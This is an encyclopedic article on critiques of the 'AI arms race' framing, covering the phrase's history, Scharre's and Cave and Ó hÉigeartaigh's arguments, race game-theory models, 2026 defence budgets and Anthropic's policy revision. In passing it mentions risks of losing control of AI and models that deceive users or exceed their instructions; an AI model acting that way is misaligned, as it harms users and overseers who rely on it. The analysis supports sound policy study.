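# Critiques of the "AI arms race" framing

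## Where the phrase "AI arms race" came from and what it claims

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition over artificial intelligence among states, above all the United States and China, and among the companies that build it. Politicians, military officials and technology executives have used the phrase since the mid-2010s. Some mean that armies are competing to put AI into weapons. Others mean that whole economies are competing to lead in a new technology, or that the first country to build a machine as capable as a person will dominate the rest. In each case they describe AI development as a contest that one side will win and the others will lose. Critics have called this race framing untrue and dangerous.

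The phrase "arms race" is much older than AI. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, traces its prominence to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were trying to build more warships than each other. The term returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. By then, many people used it as a criticism, to mean a mindless competition that wasted money and might kill everyone. Lewis adds that people who declare an arms race usually want to increase spending, embarrass whoever is in office, or prompt steps to reduce the danger.

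### From warning to slogan

The best-known early use of the phrase "AI arms race" was in an open letter that sought to prevent one. Researchers presented it on July 28, 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and the signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) described the key question as "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting."

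The signatories argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons do not need costly materials that are hard to get, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. Large numbers of cheap weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists and warlords. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their letter described a race in weapons that could still be avoided. They did not object to AI in general, and accepted that it could make battlefields safer for civilians.

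Two events in the summer of 2017 extended the idea well beyond weapons. On July 20 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition", sets out to build a first-mover advantage for China, and aims to make the country the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. These are the lines foreigners quote, but most of the plan concerns the economy and public services. The Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030, and it hoped for better medicine, elderly care and courts. It also conceded that China lagged the developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips. National defense, along with moving research results between civilian and military use in both directions, is one aim among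 many. The plan is strong evidence of ambition but weak evidence of an arms race.

Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian students, at the start of their school year, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world." The sentence is now routinely cited as evidence of an AI arms race. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin had not announced a Russian bid for that position. The Associated Press reported that he went on to call a monopoly by anyone "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Russia did not have the lead, so this was an easy promise to make. But Putin was making a prediction about power in general, and he said nothing about how fast any country was arming.

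The signatories of 2015 had wanted to prevent an arms race, but American officials then used the phrase to argue that the United States should compete harder. "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on April 9, 2018. C4ISRNET (2018), a defense technology outlet, reported that Griffin thought it was time for the United States to understand machine learning as well as its adversaries did, and that he blamed an outdated weapons-buying system. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, presented the remark alongside the Pentagon's budget request for 2019, which raised spending on uncrewed systems by 25 percent, to $9.39 billion, and covered 3,447 new air, ground and sea drones, up from 807 the year before. In 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's chief weapons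 buyer, warned in the magazine *Wired* of a "digital arms race with China" and urged the country to wake up fast.

The phrase has since become central to American policy. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Lawfare notes that the plan's first sentence places the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The same year, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the announcement as typical of the case against regulation. Neither title contains the word "arms" or makes clear what there is to win.

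### The two central critiques

An early objection came eleven days after Griffin spoke. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) accepted that the great powers were competing over military AI but questioned whether the label covered what they were doing. Two longer works have shaped the debate since.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that both talk of a race and an actual race carry risks, because each can reward cutting corners on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. It also looks for ways to describe the effort to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Cave was then executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh held the same post at CSER. They finished the paper in November 2017, within months of the Chinese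 plan and Putin's remark, and presented it in February 2018 at the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. It shared the best paper award there, according to CSER.

Paul Scharre worked in defense policy as vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had written *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an article for the *Texas National Security Review*, Scharre (2021) cited Griffin and Roper as examples of the phrase's use and answered, "There is no AI arms race." Scharre argued that states do compete over military AI, but that their spending falls far short of what security scholars mean by an arms race. Scharre also warned that the competition could still make wars faster and harder for people to control, and that belief in a race could lead armies to field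 systems they had not properly tested.

### Three things "race" can mean

In *AGI*, slides for a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed "many different competitions" then under way: national strategies, the search for research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. Only three need to be distinguished to judge the race framing.

In one of its three senses, "AI arms race" means a military build-up. Rival states expand their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and they put AI into the weapons or the systems that guide them. Only this sense fits the ordinary meaning of "arms race".

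Another is a technology race, in which firms and states compete to develop or adopt a technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has uses across the whole economy. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, and uses the industrial revolution to show how much such a technology can change the balance of power. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 and India less than 2, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. The stakes of a technology race can therefore be enormous. But Europe's lead built up over a century as one industry after another adopted the new technology, and there was no single moment when Britain won a race for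 steam power. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described the contest between the United States and China as an "adoption competition".

People who believe in a race to AGI think it does have a finish line. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They fear that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, officials think the first nation to build AGI might be able to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal or gain access to its best-kept secrets. In this view, second place is worth nothing, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds this zero-sum thinking among American policymakers and think tanks.

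The idea of a race to AGI depends on the premise that the winner takes all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether this is true as a key issue. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that there is no threshold at which a one-week lead brings supremacy, because what counts is the gap in capabilities. If Chinese systems always remained nearly as good as American ones, the United States could reach every milestone first and still dominate nobody. Believers in the race must therefore also claim that a small lead would quickly grow into a large one and that its holder could turn it into power before the others caught up or struck back.

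People often move from one of these races to another, but evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of another. In the case of Griffin's drones, a request for 3,447 uncrewed vehicles is some evidence of a military build-up, at least on one side, but it has no bearing on AGI. Even the Pentagon's main AI program of the time, Project Maven, for which it asked $93 million, was software for picking out objects in drone video, and an army could buy any amount of it without getting closer to AGI. The Chinese plan of 2017 is good evidence of a technology race, since the State Council said outright that it wanted to lead. But the plan set its targets in yuan of industrial output, and China could meet them all without building AGI or an unusual number of weapons.

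Evidence of a race to AGI likewise does not show that governments are arming. The Wire China, which calls the story of an AGI race between the United States and China misleading, notes that the leading AI companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in building AGI. That spending shows that the companies take AGI seriously. Scharre argued that adding private investment in general to the military figures makes the total much bigger but weakens the case for the word "arms", since most of that investment does not go into weapons.

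### False, harmful, or both

The claims "there is no arms race" and "talk of an arms race is dangerous" need different evidence. Testing the first means looking at budgets, government plans and definitions. The second is about cause and effect, so testing it means finding out what people do once they believe they are in a race.

The arms race framing can do harm even when it is accurate. Leaders of two states that really are racing may cut short the testing of new systems because everyone around them keeps repeating that the rival is about to win. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about the rhetoric even though they wrote that it reflected "real shifts in strategy". Hagendorff (2019) followed them in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of ethical guidelines for AI, arguing that the race makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh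 reality".

A false description can also be harmless, or even useful. Griffin was complaining about a slow purchasing system. If alarm about an arms race had only led the Pentagon to cut paperwork or hire more people to test its software, the phrase would have been inaccurate but the result good. Critics sometimes wrongly treat proof that the label is inaccurate as proof that it is dangerous. Scharre argued both points in *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, saying that the arms race story is wrong about where the risk lies and that it creates new risk by encouraging everyone to rush.

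Replying that China really is racing therefore answers only the objection that the framing is false. Accuracy still matters to the final verdict, though, because an accurate warning may do enough good to outweigh its harms. Some loss of caution might be justified to stop a rival that was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it achieves nothing if no rival is close to gaining one.

A race framing can start out false and become true. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they may speed up their own programs. Chinese officials may then see those programs, perhaps read the American speeches, and speed up in turn. The belief is now correct because people acted on it. Something like this helped bring poison gas into the First World War. According to Scharre, Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on them, and both armies suffered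 from a weapon that gave neither a significant advantage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns the heads of AI companies that China might well act first if it took their talk of Western domination seriously. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (June 2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, argues that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true.

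A finding about whether there is an arms race therefore applies only to the time it was made. Scharre wrote in 2021 that military AI did not amount to an arms race "at present". A real race in 2026 would not prove that Griffin and Roper had been right all along, because they may have either predicted the race or helped to start it. Determining which would require knowing what China would have done if American officials had never used the phrase.

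## How talk of a race could make AI less safe

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race and the race itself as separate dangers. The talk alone can do harm, because a minister who thinks a foreign rival is months from victory sees a safety review as lost time, even if the rival is nowhere near it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* adds that people who see AI research as a fierce competition may treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them altogether.

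In an actual race, a developer who spends three more months on testing may see a competitor release first, and a government that writes careful rules may see the industry grow elsewhere.

A race can also end badly because somebody wins it. In his 2019 slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed "What if race is won?" among his concerns, since the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. The risk of war rises because a country that expects to lose the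 race, and to have to submit to the winner, has a strong reason to act before the race is over.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked how researchers should respond. This is hard because warnings can backfire, as the 2015 open letter did when officials soon used its phrase for the opposite purpose. A researcher who warns that competition is making laboratories careless also tells each laboratory that the others are being careless, but silence makes it harder to agree on slowing down. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", because such claims may encourage other states to take shortcuts, and to show that they value safe systems by spending money on testing.

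The alternative framings differ mainly in how much rivalry they keep. Ó hÉigeartaigh's ideal was a globally cooperative venture, and he suggested working out models for a joint AGI project and for an agreement to share the benefits. Lawfare's framing keeps the competition but defines American leadership as having AI that is more useful, reliable and safe. One contributor to the Cambridge essay collection, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, recommends the Space Race as a comparison because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. The White House's AI Action Plan uses the same comparison to argue that America must win the AI race as it won the space race. A new analogy will probably not change many minds if both camps can use it. Lawfare's framing looks the most likely to catch on, since officials can adopt it without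 first having to trust China.

### A game between two developers

A model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helps show how talk of a race could affect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

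A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

These payoffs also work in a much simpler game, with numbers invented for illustration. Two developers can each be careful or hasty. A careful developer's AI is always safe, and a hasty developer's AI is safe 80 percent of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 70 percent of the time. At e = 0.5, a hasty developer facing a careful one gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from its own safe wins and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from its rival's, for a total of 0.71. The table gives a developer's payoff in each case.

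| Enmity and own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, careful | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| e = 0.5, hasty | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| e = 0.9, careful | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| e = 0.9, hasty | 0.59 | 0.44 |

At e = 0.5 a developer does best by copying its rival, so when both are careful or both are hasty, neither gains by switching alone. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful and 20 percent if both are hasty. The technology and the developers' values are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what each developer believes about the other.

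At e = 0.9, haste is the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival no longer helps. Both developers end up with 0.44, when they could have had 0.55 if both had taken care. With these numbers, haste is always better when e is above 0.7, and care is always better when e is below 0.375. Between those values, the better choice depends on what a developer expects its rival to do.

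Race rhetoric can therefore do harm in two ways. Officials who say the other side is ignoring safety lead listeners to expect haste from the rival, and officials who describe the rival's victory as the end of freedom raise e. The two effects also reinforce each other. At e = 0.5, a developer should switch to haste only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be hasty, but at e = 0.6, a 36 percent chance is enough. The rival hears the speeches too, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that talk of a race could draw China into one.

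Game theorists call the situation at e = 0.9 a prisoner's dilemma and the one at e = 0.5 a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each settle for a rabbit. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that people routinely mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. In the post, the two sides choose between building superintelligence and pausing. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe passes 10 percent. *Against racing to AGI* likewise concludes, with some uncertainty, that the real incentives favor racing only if the opponent races.

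In the forum post's model, how bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect where the switch comes, because nobody loses if both sides pause. In the game above, somebody always builds the AI, so fear of the rival matters a great deal. The effect of race rhetoric thus depends partly on whether people think stopping is possible.

### Why even true warnings can hurt

In the full model, teams can choose any level of safety from none to full. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others, until a further cut would no longer benefit it. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A tiny cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how far capability, as opposed to risk-taking, decides the race. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the level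 of safety. But the team would already win 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut lowers its payoff by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", when μ (the importance of capability relative to safety) is 1, two teams at maximum enmity settle at a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If their enmity is halved, the two teams become completely safe. With five teams at that lower enmity, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The paper suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

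In their model, again with μ = 1, the risk of disaster for two teams at maximum enmity rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if everyone learns everyone's capability. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. Warnings that China is only a few months behind could therefore make American developers less careful even if, as defenders of such warnings usually argue, they are accurate.

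In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts point out that the model leaves out how teams adapt their strategies over time. They also note that a team can neglect a precaution by accident, which may intensify the race and provoke long retaliation. That would be a serious problem in a stag hunt, because one mistake might convince everyone else that teams had stopped being careful.

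### When armies hurry

In Scharre's military version of the argument, armed forces cut back on testing. He thinks they could manage the risks of new AI systems more or less satisfactorily if they had no competitors. But if they are anxious to field AI first, they may accept accident-prone systems. They are already used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed over 5,000 American servicemembers.

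His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors to fly like an airplane. Four Ospreys crashed during development, killing 30 servicemembers. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. Testers had planned 103 tests of it but carried out 33, under what government investigators called "schedule pressures". In April 2000, vortex ring state caused an Osprey crash that killed 19 people.

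The case is good evidence that a military under pressure will skip tests it knows it needs. But the pressure came from the schedule and the budget, so the case is poor evidence about arms race rhetoric. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests, and no foreign country was about to field a better tiltrotor.

A slow bureaucracy doesn't guarantee safety either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Griffin and others complain that the Pentagon buys new technology too slowly. They may be right, but an order to hurry can shorten the testing without speeding up the paperwork.

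In a January 2026 AI strategy for the US Department of War (the Pentagon), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins." He told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with certification, contracting and hiring rules. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. "We are blowing up these barriers," he said in remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

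Scharre had warned about this reasoning five years before the head of the department put it in an order. The order is not evidence of an accident, and it does not establish how many tests anyone has skipped. Hegseth had other motives too, since he regarded many of the barriers as left over from older technology. But he also wrote that the United States was ahead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a comfortable lead has the least reason to give up safety. Either Hegseth thought the lead was small, or he was accepting risks that his own account of the race did not require.

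### Would developers hurry anyway?

Most of the danger might remain even if politicians stopped saying "arms race", because it may come from competition itself. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that leaves out political rhetoric. Firms in the model value being first to AGI, and whatever they spend on speed they cannot spend on safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms may keep going even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part.

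This objection is strong against the claim that rhetoric causes the whole problem, but weaker against the claim that it makes an existing problem worse. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development causes its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment works only if competitors believe it, and they will find it harder to believe if they keep hearing that their rivals will do anything to win.

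The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the race would get as bad as this suggests. In an unpublished article, *AI races*, he argues that companies are unlikely to settle on very low levels of safety, because all of them have better alternatives. For instance, they could choose at random who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, argues that a developer may prefer its enemy's safe AI to a disaster of its own making. Such a developer should compare the proportion of safety it gives up with the proportional rise in its chance of winning. With the payoffs used above and two equally safe developers, a small cut in safety is worthwhile only if the proportional loss of safety is less than e times the proportional rise in the chance of winning. At e = 0.5, giving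 up 1 percent of safety has to improve the chance of winning by more than 2 percent.

The two-developer game partly supports Ord's view. If a hasty developer's AI were safe only half the time and haste still won 70 percent of races against care, each developer would do better to be careful whatever its rival did, even at e = 0.9. But in the original game's bad outcome, the AI was safe 80 percent of the time, which is not very low but still leaves an unacceptable 20 percent chance of disaster.

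Armstrong and colleagues find equilibria with very little safety, and with none when capability hardly matters. Much depends on how much faster a developer can move by dropping precautions, which no model can determine. Ord's alternatives would help in either case, but companies would have to trust each other enough to agree on them.

A more practical objection is that armies and companies want products that work. Scharre accepts this, noting that forces want weapons they can trust and that military equipment is often sturdier than commercial equipment. But nobody knows a new system's accident rate until someone has tested it. The Pentagon, for example, never decided that the Osprey was worth the 30 lives lost in accidents. Wanting a reliable system does little to protect people who skip the tests that would reveal its faults.

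### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an unconditional safety promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive explained the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

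Anthropic explains this reasoning more fully in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It will aim to meet them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July 2026 version still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

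This is how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. The revision supports the claim that beliefs about competitors can weaken safety commitments. It is weaker evidence for the complaint about political rhetoric, since a company can expect its competitors to hurry whatever politicians say. Anthropic partly offset the retreat by adding regular public risk reports, with some outside review. But if the Chicago model is right, the old pledge may have been more useful than Anthropic acknowledged, because a believable promise to wait gives rivals a reason to wait too.

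Even when it faces competition, a company has a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions, because such a model is a bad product. But Anthropic's old pledge covered catastrophic risks that most customers would never notice, and a company that expects its rivals to keep going has much less commercial reason to delay a model because of those risks.

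## Whether AI competition fits the models of an arms race

Critics have assessed whether "arms race" is an accurate name for AI competition by looking at what AI is and how fast armies are buying it.

### A technology rather than a weapon

Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, criticized the arms race framing as inaccurate and potentially dangerous in a 2019 essay, "The Frame Problem". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) noted in its introduction to the essay that AI is many technologies, and that most of their uses are probably not military. Scharre built on the essay in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, where he argued that civilian uses of AI may matter more than military ones in the long run because productivity gains compound. James Lewis of CEPA adds that anyone could tell who led past arms races by counting battleships or missiles. He thinks the most reliable measures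 in AI are revenue and market share.

Most scholars side with Roff. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. But they accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI. Britain and Germany had an arms race in battleships, for example, even though steel and steam were used across the whole economy. Scharre therefore had to look at military spending to rule out an arms race in AI weapons.

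### Wallace's definition

Scharre's definition comes from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace on arms races and escalation. For Wallace, an arms race involves nations whose foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other and whose capabilities are roughly comparable. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the growth must come from their military rivalry rather than domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

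Scharre grants that the United States and China are arguably interdependent rivals with comparable capabilities, but he finds no abnormal growth in spending. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. A 10 percent increase in a $700 billion budget would be $70 billion, fourteen times the estimate for AI research.

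This was convincing for 2020, but the test can miss a rapid buildup of military AI. Wallace's threshold applies to growth in the whole budget, and the Pentagon could have doubled its AI spending four years in a row, from $5 billion to $80 billion, without adding $70 billion in any single year. Scharre notes that other scholars use different thresholds, but that they all look for a rapid increase in either spending or forces. By that broader standard, it makes sense to check military AI separately as well.

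### The same test in 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027. That is an increase of $441 billion, or 44 percent, according to the U.S. Government budget, far above even Wallace's highest figure. The Pentagon's share was $1.45 trillion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Of that, $350 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority.

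Officials sought even faster growth in funding for autonomy. They requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in contested areas, up from a request of $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defense program or office. The DAWG and autonomy figures largely overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports another request of $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and secure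 data centers.

These sums are not directly comparable to the $5 billion of 2020, which covered AI research. Many drones contain little AI, and Scharre told Rodriguez that people still steer most drones in Ukraine remotely. Even if all the money for autonomy counted as AI, the increase of about $40 billion would be only 9 percent of the $441 billion. Adding the whole supercomputing request would raise the share to about 16 percent. If Congress had agreed, the United States would have been arming abnormally fast, but mostly with things other than AI.

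Congress will probably not agree. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of DAWG's money depended on reconciliation. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported on November 23 that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a total closer to $1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion. The committee's summary of the same bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, about 0.6 percent of the total.

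How fast the American military budget is growing depends on whether one-time funding is counted. Congress provided about $1 trillion for 2026, of which $151.5 billion was one-time funding and roughly $850 billion was regular funding.

| Comparison with 2026 | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|
| Administration's full request, against all 2026 money | 44% |
| Senate committee's bill, against all 2026 money | about 7% |
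| Senate committee's bill, against regular 2026 money | about 26% |

The two lower figures are approximate, partly because the bill leaves out military construction and nuclear weapons. Wallace measured outlays, the money actually spent. Since the Pentagon can spread one-time money over several years, outlays will probably grow at a rate between 7 and 26 percent. The United States might therefore pass Wallace's threshold.

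An arms race involves at least two countries, however, so China's spending also matters. China's official defense budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below 10 percent. The official budget omits some military spending, and Beijing does not publish a total for military AI, so outsiders cannot repeat Scharre's 0.7 percent calculation for China.

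The cause of the American increase is also unclear. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to the fighting in Ukraine when asked about the drone funding, while the Senate committee cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These figures still support Scharre's answer, but by a smaller margin on the American side than in 2021.

The Pentagon is reorganizing as well as spending. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced the command on September 30, and a memo of November 30 calls for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command needs authorization from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law passes. The plan shows that the Pentagon takes autonomous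 weapons seriously, but not how many it will buy or whether China is responding.

The command fits Scharre's picture of an adoption competition fairly well. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that the contest was "clearly not an arms race", because AI took up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," he said, and he named the F-35 fighter as the real priority. The Senate committee's summary supports this, listing $14 billion for the F-35, more than twice the amount for drones. Scharre reasons that if American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, but the American military is five to ten years behind those American laboratories, their lead hardly matters in a war. His argument weakens if armies learn to adopt commercial models within weeks, as Hegseth has ordered.

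### Richardson's equations

Wallace's thresholds help to recognize an arms race but do not explain how one works. The classic explanation is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who worked on them in the 1930s. If two states hold stocks of arms x and y, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast that state's stock of arms grows. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b fatigue, meaning how much the cost of a state's existing arms slows its buildup. The terms g and h stand for grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make a state arm even if its rival had no weapons.

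When grievances are positive, the stocks grow without limit if the product of the two reaction coefficients, kl, is greater than the product of the two fatigue coefficients, ab. If kl is smaller than ab, both stocks settle at a fixed level.

In an example with invented numbers, two identical states each have a fatigue of 0.2, a reaction of 0.1 and a grievance of 10. Each state's stock settles at 100, where reaction (0.1 × 100) plus grievance (10) equals fatigue (0.2 × 100). If grievances rise to 15, the stocks settle at 150. If reactions rise to 0.3, the stocks never settle.

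This suggests that different kinds of race rhetoric have different effects. A speech about an old injustice might raise g, which would leave both sides with more weapons. If a speech instead persuades a government to match its rival's every move, it raises k, which can turn a stable rivalry into a runaway one.

AI is hard to fit into these equations because nobody knows what to measure as x. An army can copy a piece of software a thousand times at almost no cost, and a thousand copies of a bad targeting program may be worth less than one good program. According to Scharre, even the Pentagon has no good internal figure for its AI spending. He adds that states can count each other's planes and tanks but can't easily tell whose algorithm for steering a swarm is better. A government would then be reacting to what it believes about y, and talk of a race could influence that belief more than it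 did when states were competing over battleships.

In Richardson's model, a state arms because its rival does, but most AI investment comes from companies that want customers. Chinese laboratories also copy American ones, so someone who fitted the equations to the data would see Chinese capability rise after American capability. They might conclude that l, the coefficient for China's reaction to an American threat, was large, when the cause was imitation rather than fear.

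Researchers have therefore built other models. Hatz describes one by Stafford and colleagues that combines the nuclear rivals' fears with features of patent races, such as the advantage of being first. In this model, investing in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

### The security dilemma

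Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does. Robert Jervis defined a security dilemma in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. This can happen without any state building weapons at an abnormal speed.

Charles Glaser pointed out that when a state makes a rival less secure, the harm to that state comes from how the rival responds. A weaker rival may be easier to deter, but it may also arm until the balance is back where it started, leaving both sides poorer. The new weapons may also change war, for example by favoring whoever attacks. Glaser concluded that competing is rational in some situations even though the rival will respond, while restraint or arms control serves a state better in others.

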